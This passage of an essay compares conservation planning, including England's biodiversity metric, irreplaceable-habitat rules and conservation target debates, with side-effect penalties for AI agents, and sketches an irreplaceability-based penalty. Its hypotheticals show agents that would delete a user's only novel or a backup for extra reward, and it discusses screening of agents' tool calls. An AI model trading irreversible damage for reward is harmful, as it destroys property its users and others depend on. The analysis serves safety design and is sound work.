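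A conservation charity could therefore be confident about more than half of its list without settling the argument over formulas. The choice of formula could affect a map of protected sites more or less than it affects the list. The map may hardly change if the species that enter the list live in the same forests as the ones they replace.

Pavoine and Ricotta suggest showing each species' threat and distinctiveness values on a graph instead of combining them. Seven marsupials met the thresholds they chose for both, and the graph also shows which species fell just outside. This works well for a charity choosing which animals to help, but a program comparing thousands of sites still needs a single number for each species.

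### Paying for damage in England

Governments also use weighted scores to decide how much a developer must do to make up for damage. A biodiversity offset is habitat that someone creates or improves to compensate for habitat lost elsewhere. When an AI agent offsets, it instead undoes its own effect to return to a baseline.

In England, most developers have to leave habitats with at least 10 per cent more biodiversity value than before, a policy called biodiversity net gain. According to the government's guidance, *Understanding biodiversity net gain*, they should first try to do this on the development site, then on other land. As a last resort, they can buy credits from the government, which spends the money on new habitat. The landowner has to maintain the habitat for at least 30 years. Since 6 August 2026, developments of 0.2 hectares or less have been exempt. The policy has covered new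 applications for major infrastructure since 2 November, as Defra, the UK's environment department, announced in *Biodiversity Net Gain for major infrastructure projects* (2026).

Developers calculate the value in biodiversity units, using formulas from Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023). For existing habitat measured by area, the formula is

$$\text{units} = \text{area} \times \text{distinctiveness} \times \text{condition} \times \text{strategic significance}.$$

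Area is in hectares. Distinctiveness here depends on the type of habitat and ranges from 0 for sealed surfaces such as tarmac to 8 for highly threatened habitats. Condition ranges from 1 for poor to 3 for good in most habitats. Strategic significance is 1, or up to 1.15 if the habitat is in a place that matters for local nature plans.

New habitat may fail or take years to develop, so the formula for creating it has three more factors:

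$$\text{units} = \text{area} \times \text{distinctiveness} \times \text{condition} \times \text{strategic significance} \times \text{difficulty} \times \text{time} \times \text{location}.$$

The difficulty factor ranges from 1 for habitats that are easy to create to 0.1 for the hardest. The time factor falls by 3.5 per cent for each year the habitat needs to reach its intended condition. The location factor is 1 if the new habitat is on site or in the same local area, 0.75 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.5 if it is further away.

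A developer who destroys one hectare of lowland calcareous grassland, a habitat that grows on chalk and limestone, would calculate its value by multiplying its area by its scores for distinctiveness, condition and strategic significance. The grassland scores 6 for distinctiveness. If it also scores 2 for moderate condition and 1 for having no special strategic significance, it is worth $1 \times 6 \times 2 \times 1 = 12$ units.

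New grassland of the same kind is hard to create, which gives a difficulty factor of 0.33, and takes ten years to reach moderate condition, which gives a time factor of 0.70. If the developer creates it nearby on bare ground worth zero units, each hectare yields $6 \times 2 \times 1 \times 0.33 \times 0.70 \times 1 = 2.77$ units, so replacing the 12 lost units takes about 4.3 hectares. If the new grassland is far enough away to have a location factor of 0.5, replacing them takes about 8.7 hectares. The developer must also provide another 1.2 units to meet the required 10 per cent gain.

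If only the units counted, the developer would have an incentive to create a habitat that is easier to establish. "Other neutral grassland", a more common type, has a distinctiveness of only 4 but a difficulty factor of 1, and reaches moderate condition in five years. Each hectare earns 6.70 units, so less than 2 hectares would cover the 13.2 units. This would save the developer land but replace a scarce habitat in England with a common one.

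The metric's trading rules prevent this. Under Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), developers must replace a habitat of high distinctiveness with the same type of habitat. They can replace one of medium distinctiveness with another medium habitat from the same broad group, or with any habitat of higher distinctiveness. They can use any kind of area habitat for the remaining 1.2 units only after they have made up for these losses. They can't exchange area units for the separate units that measure hedgerows and watercourses. England's system therefore values each habitat in units but limits which habitats can make up for its loss.

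The user guide describes the units as a proxy for biodiversity and warns that the metric is no substitute for expert advice. The metric scores types of habitat, not the species that live in a particular field. Two similar chalk grasslands in the same condition are worth the same number of units, even if one has the last population of a butterfly. The metric does not override other laws that may protect the butterfly.

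### Habitats without a price

England treats some habitats differently because developers can't replace them. The government's guidance, *How to treat irreplaceable habitat for biodiversity net gain*, lists eight: lowland fens, blanket bogs, coastal sand dunes, limestone pavements, two kinds of saltmarsh vegetation (cordgrass and Mediterranean scrub), ancient woodland, and individual ancient or veteran trees.

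*The Biodiversity Gain Requirements (Irreplaceable Habitat) Regulations 2024* (2024), for example, define ancient woodland as land continuously wooded since at least 1600. In *Irreplaceable habitats and BNG* (2023), Defra called these eight habitats an initial list and planned to consult on a broader definition in 2024. The guidance still named the same eight in November 2026.

Developers have to record these habitats in the calculation tool, which removes any damaged habitat from the calculation instead of assigning a value to the damage. Planning authorities should allow such a loss only in exceptional circumstances, and the developer has to agree compensation designed for that case. This compensation doesn't count towards the 10 per cent gain, and the developer can't use government credits for it. Improving an irreplaceable habitat can count towards the gain, as long as the development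 doesn't damage any.

The time factor shows why ordinary multipliers would not work for an ancient wood. The metric stops reducing it after about 30 years, at 0.32, so a habitat that takes 400 years to develop gets the same factor as one that takes 40. Based on time alone, a developer could replace one hectare of 400-year-old woodland with about three hectares of saplings. If the factor kept falling by 3.5 per cent a year for 400 years, the developer would need more than 1.5 million hectares, which would in effect be a ban.

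The list mainly covers habitats that are hard to restore, rather than ones that are irreplaceable in the planners' sense. An ancient wood is on the list even if a reserve system could use any of dozens of others nearby instead. Chalk grassland isn't, although a particular field could be essential for meeting the target for a butterfly. A developer can check a fixed list before buying land, but the list doesn't change when a habitat or species becomes scarcer.

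### A market in irreplaceability

In *Systematic nature positive markets*, Alex Bush, Katherine Simpson and Nick Hanley tested a price that responds to scarcity. Developers in their simulated market paid for the irreplaceability of the sites they built on, rather than the area and condition of the habitat. They could make up for losing one species' habitat by restoring another's, as long as the market stayed on course to meet the targets for both.

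One credit scheme for developers scores a site for each species using a measure from Baisero and colleagues, which divides the amount at the site by the amount the region can lose and still meet its target. If the region can lose 100 hectares of a butterfly's habitat, a site with 20 hectares scores $20/100 = 0.2$. After developers have built on 60 hectares elsewhere, the region can lose only 40 more, and the same site scores 0.5. After they have built on 80, it scores 1 and nobody can build on it. The number of credits a developer needs to buy is the sum of the site's scores for all species.

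The simulated landscape was a grid of 4,096 sites, initially 70 per cent farmland, 20 per cent conservation land and 10 per cent developed land. The researchers invented three communities of 200 species and ran the market with between 5 and 50 species at a time, repeating each simulation ten times. For each species, they set a target equal to the existing amount plus 20 per cent of what farmers could restore, so meeting the targets would require a net gain.

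In each round, the program chose the site where a developer would pay most for each unit of irreplaceability lost, excluding any site essential for a species. It then found the farmer who would accept the least for each unit gained, and recalculated every site's score after the trade. Trading continued until all the targets were met or no developer would pay what a farmer wanted.

The researchers compared this with three simpler ways of scoring a site. The percentages are the shares of simulations that met every target:

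| How the market scored a site | Met every target |
|---|---|
| Total irreplaceability | All, as long as developers could afford to keep trading |
| Species weighted by rarity, with weights updated after each trade | 2% |
| Species weighted by rarity at the start, with fixed weights | 22% |
| Number of species | 1% |

The irreplaceability market was also fairly efficient. The land it protected cost 2 to 11 per cent more than the cheapest possible plan, and the gap narrowed as the number of species grew. When one of the simpler markets did meet every target, it used more sites and cost 15 to 30 per cent more than the irreplaceability market.

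Fixed weights for rarity did better than updated ones, even though updated weights use newer information. Bush and his co-authors attribute this to setting targets in proportion to how much of each species was available. They would not expect fixed weights to work even this often with other kinds of targets.

The comparison favoured irreplaceability in a more basic way, because the researchers judged every market by whether it met the targets, but only the irreplaceability market used those targets to set its prices. Its success shows that a market can work towards a set of conservation targets through separate private deals, but not that the targets were right. The market would work towards bad targets just as efficiently. The researchers acknowledge that it could achieve no net loss or a net gain depending on which targets the authorities chose.

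The market's prices amount to a ramp-shaped benefit function, which rises until a species reaches its target and then stays flat. After that point, the species adds nothing to the score of any other site, and a developer can build on its remaining habitat without paying for that species. A species that nobody has included gets no protection, so the paper recommends covering as many species and habitats as possible and setting aside extra sites for those that are poorly known.

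A real market would also face difficulties that the simulation left out. In the simulation, new habitat appeared without delay or failure, and recalculating prices cost nothing. Real regulators would need up-to-date information about every species in the region, even in places where nobody was trading. Developers might hesitate to plan around prices that changed after each sale, and a farmer whose land was needed to meet a target could demand far more than the cost of managing it. The guarantee also depends on requiring developers to take part.

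### Prices and prohibitions

One simulated market sets a price for the loss of a site, but prohibits the loss once the site becomes essential. England's biodiversity metric assigns values to most habitats, while eight fall under a separate rule. Both systems include a prohibition because a large enough gain could outweigh any finite value placed on a site or habitat.

An AI agent with a side-effect penalty can still cause damage if the reward is large enough. If an agent loses 1,000 points for deleting the only copy of a novel and earns 10 points for each old file it converts, it scores higher by deleting the novel when this frees enough space to convert 200 more files. The designer can raise the penalty to 10,000 points, but converting 2,000 more files would outweigh that too. A prohibition rules out deleting the novel regardless of how many more files the agent could convert.

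Prohibitions suit cases like this, where the designer can name what to protect. Krakovna and colleagues argue that constraints on AI agents likewise work well if designers know exactly what an agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general rule against side effects, as the omelette shows. England's list is specific enough to work as a constraint because it has only eight entries, and developers can look up many ancient woods in a national inventory. A ban on damaging any habitat would stop nearly all building.

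Even a short list can lead to a conflict. Lowland fens and coastal sand dunes are both on England's list, but the sea might be about to flood a fen when the only place for a wall to stop it is across dunes. A rule against causing damage would forbid the wall, so the fen would be lost. If the rule also covered allowing damage, it would forbid both building the wall and letting the fen flood. Infinite penalties would not help an agent decide, because both options would score minus infinity.

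Strict protection can also lead to unrealistic demands. POST (2026), the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research, describes a dispute over the rules for nuclear power stations. The Fingleton review of nuclear regulation concluded that conservation bodies applied the precautionary principle too rigidly, leading to unrealistic demands for compensation. The government's response included a "streamlined" version of biodiversity net gain for major infrastructure. POST also points out that some damage, such as building on deep peat in the uplands, may be impossible to compensate for. People can also value nature in a particular place, and new habitat elsewhere doesn't replace that.

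These points support different changes to the rules. If a developer can't compensate for losing a bog, demanding more compensation doesn't protect it and only obscures the decision the authorities have to make, which is whether to refuse permission or accept the loss.

In England, a planning authority or a government minister decides the exceptional cases and can compare the fen with the dunes, which the list provides no way to do. An agent could refer such conflicts to its user when there is time. If it has to act alone, it needs weights for the protected features too, for use only when every option would damage at least one of them. An agent on a failing server could then save the novel and lose a protected but replaceable database, but it would still not be allowed to sacrifice the novel for a faster file conversion.

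## Who decides how much is enough?

England's metric and the simulated market both start from numbers that somebody chose, such as a 10 per cent gain or a target for each species. Irreplaceability scores also depend on these targets. Conservationists have argued for decades about whether science can supply these numbers.

### The price of an owl's survival

In *The How-Much-Is-Enough Myth* (2008), George Wilhere, a biologist at Washington State's wildlife department, argued that science alone cannot decide how much is enough. He began with the minimum viable population, the smallest number of animals that gives a population a probability $p$ of surviving for $T$ years. Biologists can estimate how the chance of survival rises with the number of animals. Suppose they find that 400 frogs have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and 900 frogs have a 99 per cent chance. Someone must still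 decide which chance is good enough before either number can be called the minimum.

Setting $p$ to 1 would avoid the decision, but no action can guarantee that a population survives. The time span also matters, because a population with a 95 per cent chance of lasting one century has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten if the risk stays constant. Planners who accept 95 per cent for each of 100 species should expect to lose about five of them. Wilhere concludes that asking how much is enough means asking how much risk of extinction society will accept, which he regards as an ethical judgement.

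Conservation planners face the same choice, because they have to set targets before a program can look for sites. Wilhere cites a plan for the Yellowstone region by the conservation biologist Reed Noss and his colleagues, who wrote that they had picked targets they "felt comfortable with". He praises them for admitting this, since many other plans left the judgement unstated.

Wilhere then cites a 1994 estimate by Montgomery and colleagues of the cost of protecting the northern spotted owl over 150 years. Raising its chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.91 would cost $1.4 billion, and raising it from 0.94 to 0.95 would cost $3.8 billion. A society willing to pay $2 billion for one percentage point would therefore stop between 0.91 and 0.94. For the San Joaquin kit fox, reducing the risk by a given amount cost about 30 times as much at a survival probability of 0.985 as at 0.925.

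Biologists usually set $p$ at 0.90 or 0.95. In an informal experiment with about 1,250 college students, nearly all of them chose one of those two values. Wilhere doesn't find this agreement reassuring, because neither group had to give anything up for the safety they chose.

The estimates are old and cover only two animals, so the exact prices matter less than how steeply they rise. Under this argument, scientists still have plenty to do, because whether 400 frogs are enough is a factual question once a government has chosen $p$ and $T$.

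### Targets from politics and from evidence

Svancara, Brannon and Scott (2005), in *Policy-Driven Versus Evidence-Based Conservation*, reviewed 222 targets for the share of a country or region to conserve. Evidence-based targets were on average nearly three times as high as policy-driven ones. Tear, Kareiva and colleagues (2005), in *How Much Is Enough?*, report the review's averages. Policy-driven targets averaged 13.1 per cent of the land, targets from assessments of what a region needs to conserve averaged 30.6 per cent, and targets from studies of the thresholds at which habitat loss does serious harm averaged 41.6 per cent.

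The gap suggests that governments have aimed well below what biologists think is necessary. It doesn't follow that the higher numbers contain no value judgements. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Conservation Target Setting* describes a method by Desmet and Cowling that shows where such a judgement enters. The number of species in an area tends to grow as a power $z$ of its size, so the share of land needed to include a share $s$ of the species is

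$$a = s^{1/z}.$$

If surveys give a $z$ of 0.3, planners need about 10 per cent of the land to include half the species, 38 per cent to include three-quarters and 70 per cent to include nine-tenths. Someone still has to choose $s$, the share of species to include, because the surveys only provide $z$.

Desmet and Cowling tried the method on the Succulent Karoo in South Africa. A target of 10 per cent would not have conserved the majority of species in most of its vegetation types. They also found that some types of land need more protection than others, so a single percentage would protect some types too little and waste effort on others. Setting the same percentage for every habitat therefore has much the same fault as giving every feature of a robot's environment the same weight.

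In 2012, Noss and several colleagues argued that experts' personal values inevitably influence modest conservation targets as well as ambitious ones. They argued that the more common bias is timidity, because experts work in societies committed to economic growth. They cited estimates that conservation should be a primary aim on 25 to 75 per cent of a typical region, and proposed a global target of 50 per cent. They chose a figure slightly above the middle of the recent estimates as a buffer against uncertainty. As Wilhere argued, the size of that buffer depends on how much risk someone is willing to take.

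Wilhere, Maguire and colleagues (2012) published a reply called *Conflation of values and science*. Leona Svancara was a co-author, although Wilhere had earlier listed her 2005 review among the papers that perpetuated the myth.

The two sides agree on much. Noss had already written an essay, *Values Are a Good Thing in Conservation Biology*, in which he recalled developers destroying the places he loved as a child. Wilhere thinks scientists may campaign for nature as long as they publicly separate their ethical judgements from their scientific ones. They differ mainly over whether a scientist can call a target such as 50 per cent scientifically defensible without saying how much risk it assumes people will accept.

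In *How percentage-protected targets can support positive biodiversity outcomes* (2022), Carroll and Noss accept that such targets unavoidably combine science with values. They compare the targets with climate policy, in which governments negotiate a limit on warming, such as 1.5 or 2°C, and scientists work out how far emissions have to fall. The scientists' step is harder for wildlife, because biodiversity has no single measure like the average global temperature, and a region with many species found nowhere else needs more protected land than a uniform one. Woodley et al. (2019) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the global target at the time, 17 per cent of land, was too low, but they found no unequivocal answer for what the right percentage would be.

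Tear and colleagues, who included Wilhere, propose a similar division of labour. Society sets a goal, and scientists set the measurable objectives that would achieve it, without lowering them to suit the budget. The objectives depend heavily on the goal. A zoo might be enough to keep a salmon species from going extinct, but sustaining a commercial fishery or supplying nutrients to the surrounding forests takes far more fish.

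Tear and colleagues have evidence that people often blur the two steps. More than a quarter of the recovery plans for threatened and endangered species in the United States set numerical targets no higher than the existing population size or number of populations. They suspect that the plans' writers chose numbers that were politically acceptable. Another possibility is that each generation of wildlife managers treats the conditions at the start of its careers as normal, and so expects less than the one before.

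The weak point in their scheme is the step from a goal in words to a goal in numbers. In their example, they translate the long-term survival of the spotted owl in Washington into a 95 per cent chance of surviving for 100 years. Many people who support the goal would disagree about the numbers, especially after seeing what the last few percentage points cost.

### Does a target permit the loss of everything else?

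Other critics object to targets altogether. Carwardine and colleagues answer six common objections and concede part of most of them:

| Objection | Reply | What they concede |
|---|---|---|
| Targets license the destruction of whatever lies outside them | A target is a minimum and implies nothing about the remaining land | People do misread targets this way |
| Targets are too low | Planners can base them on what each species needs | The usual political targets of 10 to 30 per cent lack scientific validity |
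| Plans miss important places and override experts | Experts should guide and supplement every plan | The objection is valid if planners rely on the program alone |
| Plans are unachievable | Ambitious targets can guide funding and the order of work | This can be true in the short term |
| Targets don't work in intact landscapes | The Great Barrier Reef plan put at least 20 per cent of every marine habitat off limits to fishing | Intact places may need higher targets |
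| Targets can't deal with complications such as climate change | Newer methods take many of these into account | They do so in simplistic ways |

Their reply to the first objection is right about what a target means, but governments can still use one as an excuse. Whether the excuse works depends on the surrounding rules. Carwardine and colleagues expect other laws, such as limits on land clearing and fishing, to protect nature outside reserves. The simulated market for irreplaceability had no such laws to protect a species' remaining habitat once the species had reached its target. Similarly, an AI agent told to keep at least three backups of a database might delete the fourth to save space if its side-effect measure gave no value to backups beyond the third.

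Carwardine and colleagues take the second objection further than many critics. They point out that even fully protecting every known feature would not guarantee that wildlife survives, because earlier damage may already have doomed some species and new threats will appear. They therefore see targets as partly a matter of fairness, and suggest giving all features an equal chance of persisting. This can require protecting very unequal areas of land, since a wide-ranging eagle may need thousands of hectares to have the same chance as a snail with ten.

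### Errors that favour development

A statistical convention can also hide someone's tolerance for risk. Before approving a large project, authorities often require an environmental impact assessment, a study of the damage the project would do. *Ratchet effects revisited* (2025) argues that the usual statistics make these assessments lenient towards developers.

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, which means reporting an effect that isn't there, and often aim for a 20 per cent chance of missing a real one. This makes sense in a laboratory, where a false alarm can send other scientists down a useless path and a missed effect usually just ends the project. In an impact assessment, finding no effect means that construction can begin, so the more common error is the one that does the damage. *Ratchet effects revisited* works out the results for 100 imaginary projects:

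| Outcome | If 20 of the projects are harmful | If 80 are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless projects judged harmful | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful projects judged harmless | 4 | 16 |

Even when the two errors are equally common, losses build up over many decisions, because blocking a harmless project leaves nature as it was while approving a harmful one makes it worse. Environmental monitoring also often can't detect changes smaller than about 25 per cent, and many small losses can add up to a large one.

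The paper suggests making the two error rates equal, assessing the riskiest projects a second time, and restoring habitat to offset the remaining losses. Its numbers illustrate the logic and don't measure how often real assessments, which include further checks, go wrong. The paper recommends comparing past predictions with what happened.

A program that screens an AI agent's actions faces the same two errors, but harmful actions are likely to be a much smaller share of the total. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 would be harmful, and the program has the same error rates. It stops 495 harmless calls and misses 20 harmful ones. If each false alarm makes the user click once and each miss destroys someone's database, the program isn't cautious enough, though a developer who compared only the number of errors would conclude that it was far too cautious. To balance the two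 error rates, the developer has to decide how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent the loss of one database.

### Thirty per cent by 2030

Nearly 200 countries have agreed to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its seas by 2030. According to Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature*, national pledges would reach only about 23 per cent. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reported in October that the world was off track to meet the 23 targets, including this one. Carroll and Noss think 30 per cent is probably inadequate in the long term but may be the most societies can manage by 2030.

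A global percentage also doesn't specify who gives up what. A new reserve may benefit the whole world while the people living in it lose hunting grounds, grazing or income. Governments created some early reserves by forcing people off their land. *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting divide between planners who use large datasets to choose the best places and conservationists who want local communities to lead.

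Planners using a global map may treat a sacred forest like any other square. Local projects may lack the money to resist a mining company, and may concentrate on places that are easy to reach instead of those with the most threatened wildlife. They can also duplicate one another because nobody checks what each site adds to the whole.

Silvestro and colleagues want to combine the two in CAPTAIN, a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose areas for protection. It would first propose a plan based on extinction risks and costs. Local people would then compare alternative plans, mark important places on a map or explain their concerns, and the program would turn their answers into a second source of reward. A scaling factor $\alpha$ sets how much local preferences count relative to the biological targets.

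Local people disagree with one another too, and a program that averages their answers may give too much influence to whoever is easiest to reach. The paper considers giving disadvantaged groups a larger weight, but warns that an average could still produce a compromise that satisfies nobody. It prefers to choose the plan $\pi$ that does best for the group it serves worst:

$$\pi^\star = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_i R_i(\pi),$$

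where $R_i(\pi)$ is how well the plan serves group $i$. Suppose one plan scores 9, 9 and 1 for fishers, farmers and hunters, and another scores 5 for each of them. The first has the higher average, but this rule picks the second. It would still pick the second if the hunters' score under the first plan rose to 4.9, even though the other two groups would lose far more than the hunters gained.

No one has yet tried the proposal with real communities. Silvestro and colleagues plan to test the software first with language models playing the parts of local people, but only to find technical faults. They say that simulated answers can't replace real ones, partly because the models' training data contain so little Indigenous knowledge. Someone also has to choose $\alpha$. To make that choice clearer, Silvestro and colleagues suggest varying $\alpha$ to show what wildlife and local people would each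 gain or lose.

### The risk in an agent's settings

The weights and penalty strength of an AI agent express a tolerance for risk in the same way as a survival probability does. Suppose a shortcut earns an agent $r$ extra points but has a probability $q$ of destroying a file. With a penalty strength of $\beta$ and a weight of $w$ on the file, the agent takes the shortcut whenever

$$q < \frac{r}{\beta w}.$$

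If the shortcut is worth 1 point and $\beta w$ is 100, the agent accepts any risk below 1 per cent. Doubling the penalty strength halves the risk it will accept for every feature, while doubling the file's weight halves it only for that file. But if the shortcut is worth 10 points, the agent accepts any risk below 10 per cent. A designer who wants to keep the risk below 1 per cent whatever the reward therefore needs to limit the probability directly.

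Given such a limit, a designer can calculate how reliable each action must be. If an agent makes 1,000 risky calls a year and its owner wants a 99 per cent chance of losing nothing, each call can fail at most about once in 100,000 times. But the designer can't calculate the 99 per cent itself. One owner might be happy with it, while a company that sells the agent to 1,000 such owners should expect about ten of them to lose something every year.

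Wilhere offers several remedies for conservation scientists, and most would also suit people who design or test agents. The first is to state openly that a target is a value judgement and only one of several possible policies. He borrows the term "stealth policy advocacy" for presenting such a judgement as a scientific result. A company that describes its agent's default settings simply as "safe" does something similar. It could instead state what the agent will risk, for how much benefit, and who decided this was acceptable.

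He also asks scientists to report results for a range of targets, including some that make them uncomfortable, and to work with economists on the cost of each. Wainwright and Eckersley came close to this when they published SafeLife results for four penalty strengths. On the levels with spawners, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 lowered the agent's reward by about 1.2 percentage points for each 0.01 reduction in the green damage score. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the reward by about 3.2 points for the same improvement, so further protection meant giving up more, as it did with the owl.

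Part of that loss in reward came from a poor measure, which also counted the yellow cells. On other levels with spawners, attainable utility preservation reduced side effects without losing reward, so a table of these losses should compare different methods as well as different penalty strengths. Otherwise, people may accept damage because they think avoiding it requires giving up a lot of reward, when the loss is due to the method.

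Testing a range is harder for the weights, because an agent may have hundreds of them. If each of 100 features could have a low, medium or high weight, there would be more than $10^{47}$ combinations. A designer could instead prepare a few contrasting sets of weights, such as one favouring the user's files, one favouring other people's work and one favouring privacy, and show how the agent's behaviour differs between them. Wilhere would also want the person choosing a set to understand that the choice is theirs, because someone who clicks past a settings page may not realise they have decided how much risk their colleagues will bear.

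### When someone else bears the damage

The user is the natural person to choose when only the user's property is at stake, but in many cases other people's property is at stake. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user decide how much extra time an agent may spend avoiding damage, even if the rug in its path belongs to a neighbour, so the user can save time by letting the agent dirty the neighbour's rug. Leaving the decision to the developer may not help the neighbour either, if other developers put their product and clients first as the ones at IBM did.

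The people affected have a stronger claim to set the weights, but they have the opposite incentive. In the shared codebase where agents did each other favours, the team that ran the payment service could ask for an enormous weight on all its tests. Like Wilhere's students, it would be choosing a level of safety without giving anything up for it, and other teams might then be unable to get anything done. The company could give each team 100 points to divide among its services, so that a team would have to show that it cares more about payments than about a weekly report. This would not settle whether payments matter more than another team's shipping service, so a manager responsible for both would have to decide how many points each team receives.

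A workable arrangement might let the owner of a file or service set its minimum protection, have a common authority settle conflicts between owners, and let the user make the agent more careful but not less. Under England's rules, a developer can similarly create more habitat than the law requires, but can't lower a habitat's value in the metric or remove an ancient wood from the list.

Compensation can make agreement easier. Silvestro and colleagues expect communities to want something in return for restrictions on hunting, such as a share of tourism revenue or stronger rights to their land. An agent's user could similarly offer to pay for cleaning the neighbour's rug. The neighbour's answer would be better evidence of how much the rug matters than the user's guess, provided the neighbour is free to refuse. A river can't answer an offer, and neither can people not yet born, so somebody has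 to speak for them. In conservation, that has usually been a government. An agent that can damage a river needs limits that its user can't relax.

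## Would irreplaceability make a better side-effect measure?

Conservation planners value a site more highly as the alternatives to it disappear, but the penalties AI researchers have tried give a feature the same weight however many similar things remain. No published side-effect measure appears to use irreplaceability or scarcity this way. A designer could build one from parts the two fields already use, but it would be untested.

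### Scores that come close

SafeLife's test score is probably the closest thing in AI research to a measure of irreplaceability, because Wainwright and Eckersley divide the damage by the amount the agent could have damaged. Destroying 10 of 20 green cells therefore scores worse than destroying 10 of 200. But within a level, destroying the last green cell counts no more than destroying the first.

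*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for grading risks taken by language-model agents, considers how severe a harm is, how far it spreads, how much other systems or people depend on what is affected, and whether anyone can reverse the effect. Reversibility overlaps with scarcity, since an owner can restore a deleted file if there is a backup. But if an agent deletes one of two copies, the deletion is reversible, yet a single disk failure could now destroy the file.

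Conservation has a closer model in *LIFE* (Eyres, Ball and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how a change in land use affects the number of species that will die out within 100 years. For each of 30,875 land vertebrates, it divides the species' current habitat area by the area it would have if people had never altered the land. It raises this ratio to a power to estimate the species' chance of survival, then adds up the changes in that chance across all the species.

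Suppose a species originally had 1,000 square kilometres of habitat and the power is 0.25, the value Eyres and colleagues use as an illustration. Losing 100 square kilometres lowers its chance of survival by 0.03 if the habitat was intact, by 0.11 if only 200 were left, and by 0.56 if those were the last 100.

This score has most of the parts of a side-effect measure, including a curve that makes the last losses count the most, but it doesn't weight things by their value. *Food impacts on species extinction risks*, which applies the score to food production, treats all species equally, whatever their threat status. That is defensible for species, but an agent working on a company's computers needs a second number to weight a customer database more heavily than a draft memo.

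### Building the measure

The designer first sorts features into kinds, so that things of the same kind can replace one another. All the copies of a customer database might form one kind, and all the copies of a draft another. Each kind $k$ then gets a value $v_k$, which says how much it matters, and a benefit function $u_k(n)$, which says how much of that value is secure when $n$ examples are left. The penalty is the value lost compared with the baseline:

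$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_k \max\big\{0,\; v_k\,[\,u_k(n'_k) - u_k(n_k)\,]\big\}.$$

Here $n'_k$ is the number of examples in the baseline state and $n_k$ is the number in the actual state. The maximum sets gains to zero, so an agent can't make up for losing a database by producing more drafts.

A simple benefit function for things that people need only one of is

$$u(n) = 1 - 2^{-n}.$$

This is the probability that at least one copy survives if each has an even chance of being lost for some other reason. With three copies it is 0.875, with two 0.75, with one 0.5, and with none 0. The table shows what each deletion costs if the database has a value of 10 and the draft has a value of 1 or 3:

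| Copies left | Fall in $u$ | Database, $v$ = 10 | Draft, $v$ = 1 | Draft, $v$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Two to one | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One to none | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose an agent has to delete either one of three copies of the database or the only copy of the draft. If the draft has a value of 1, the agent deletes it, because 0.5 is less than 1.25. If the draft has a value of 3, the 0.5 becomes 1.5, so the agent deletes a copy of the database instead. The choice switches when the draft's value passes 2.5. The number of copies affects that threshold, but somebody still has to judge how much the draft is worth.

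An irreplaceability measure gives the last of three vases the most protection, whereas relative reachability, which weights every state equally, gives the same three numbers in the opposite order and so protects the last vase least.

The measure also handles an agent that finds two identical files, decides that each is replaceable, and deletes both. The penalty for the first deletion is a quarter of the file's value. The penalty for the second is half, because only one copy is left, much as site C became essential in the four-site example after fire destroyed B.

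Real copies rarely have a 50% chance of being lost. If each has a probability $p$ of being lost, the benefit function becomes $1 - p^n$, and deleting the only copy loses $1/p^2$ times as much benefit as deleting one of three. This ratio is 4 when $p$ is 0.5, 10,000 when it is 0.01, and about 1.2 when it is 0.9. The designer can estimate $p$ from records of failed disks and corrupted backups, but no such records exist for $v$.

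The counts can help even if every value is the same. Suppose the agent has to free up space on a disk with 400 old files, one of which is the only recording of a grandmother's voice. Every file has a value of 1, and each copy on the disk has a 1 in 2 chance of being lost even if the agent leaves it alone. Publishers hold copies of the other 399 files, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disappearing. Deleting one of those 399 files raises the expected loss by 0.0005, and deleting all of them raises it by about 0.2. Deleting the recording raises it by 0.5, so the agent would delete it last, even if nobody had said it was precious.

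Other kinds of object need differently shaped value curves. If a family of six has six chairs and one breaks, someone has nowhere to sit, so the value of chairs might rise in a straight line up to six and then level off.

### Which things can replace each other?

Described in enough detail, every object is unique. Two vases from the same factory have different scratches, and two copies of a file have different dates. If the designer treats every object as its own kind, the penalty for every loss is $0.5v$, and scarcity makes no difference. If the designer treats all files as one kind, an agent can delete the only copy of a novel almost without penalty, because thousands of other files remain.

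We can't determine the right level of detail from physics. *simplified preferences needed simplified preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts preserving vases with preserving the convection currents in a room. The exact pattern of air has probably never occurred before and won't occur again, but nobody would miss it. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. A measure that treated each possible person as a separate kind would count almost any movement as causing an irreplaceable loss.

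The best reply is to group things by what people would accept as a replacement. If the owner of a broken mug would be happy with another from the same box, the mugs are one kind. Deciding what people would accept is still a question about human values, but it is probably easier than deciding how much a mug is worth compared with a carpet. Some things will have no acceptable replacement. Westeren, in a London School of Economics thesis on climate policy, defends the widespread view that some things have irreplaceable value.

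One object can belong to several kinds. A novel signed by its author is one of a million copies of the text and also the only copy with that inscription. If the text has a value of 10, losing one copy in a million counts as almost no loss. If the inscription has a value of 4, losing it counts as a loss of 2. The owner may care about both, while a neighbour who borrows the book may care only about the text.

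Replacements can also be partial, and the EDGE2 score for endangered species shows one way to account for this. *The EDGE2 protocol* (Gumbs, Gray and colleagues, 2023) measures how distinctive a species is by adding up lengths of the branches that lead to it on the evolutionary tree. The branch that leads to that species alone counts in full. The length of a shared branch is multiplied by the chance that all the other species on it will die out. If a species shares a branch of 10 million years with two others, each with an even chance of extinction, the branch adds $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ million years.

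A designer could treat two versions of a report in the same way. Suppose the text they share has a value of 9 and the text unique to each version has a value of 1. The penalty for deleting one version is $0.25 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.75$, and the penalty for then deleting the other is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. The first penalty would be 2.5 if the versions were identical and 5 if they had nothing in common. The designer now has to decide how much of their value the versions share, rather than whether they are the same thing.

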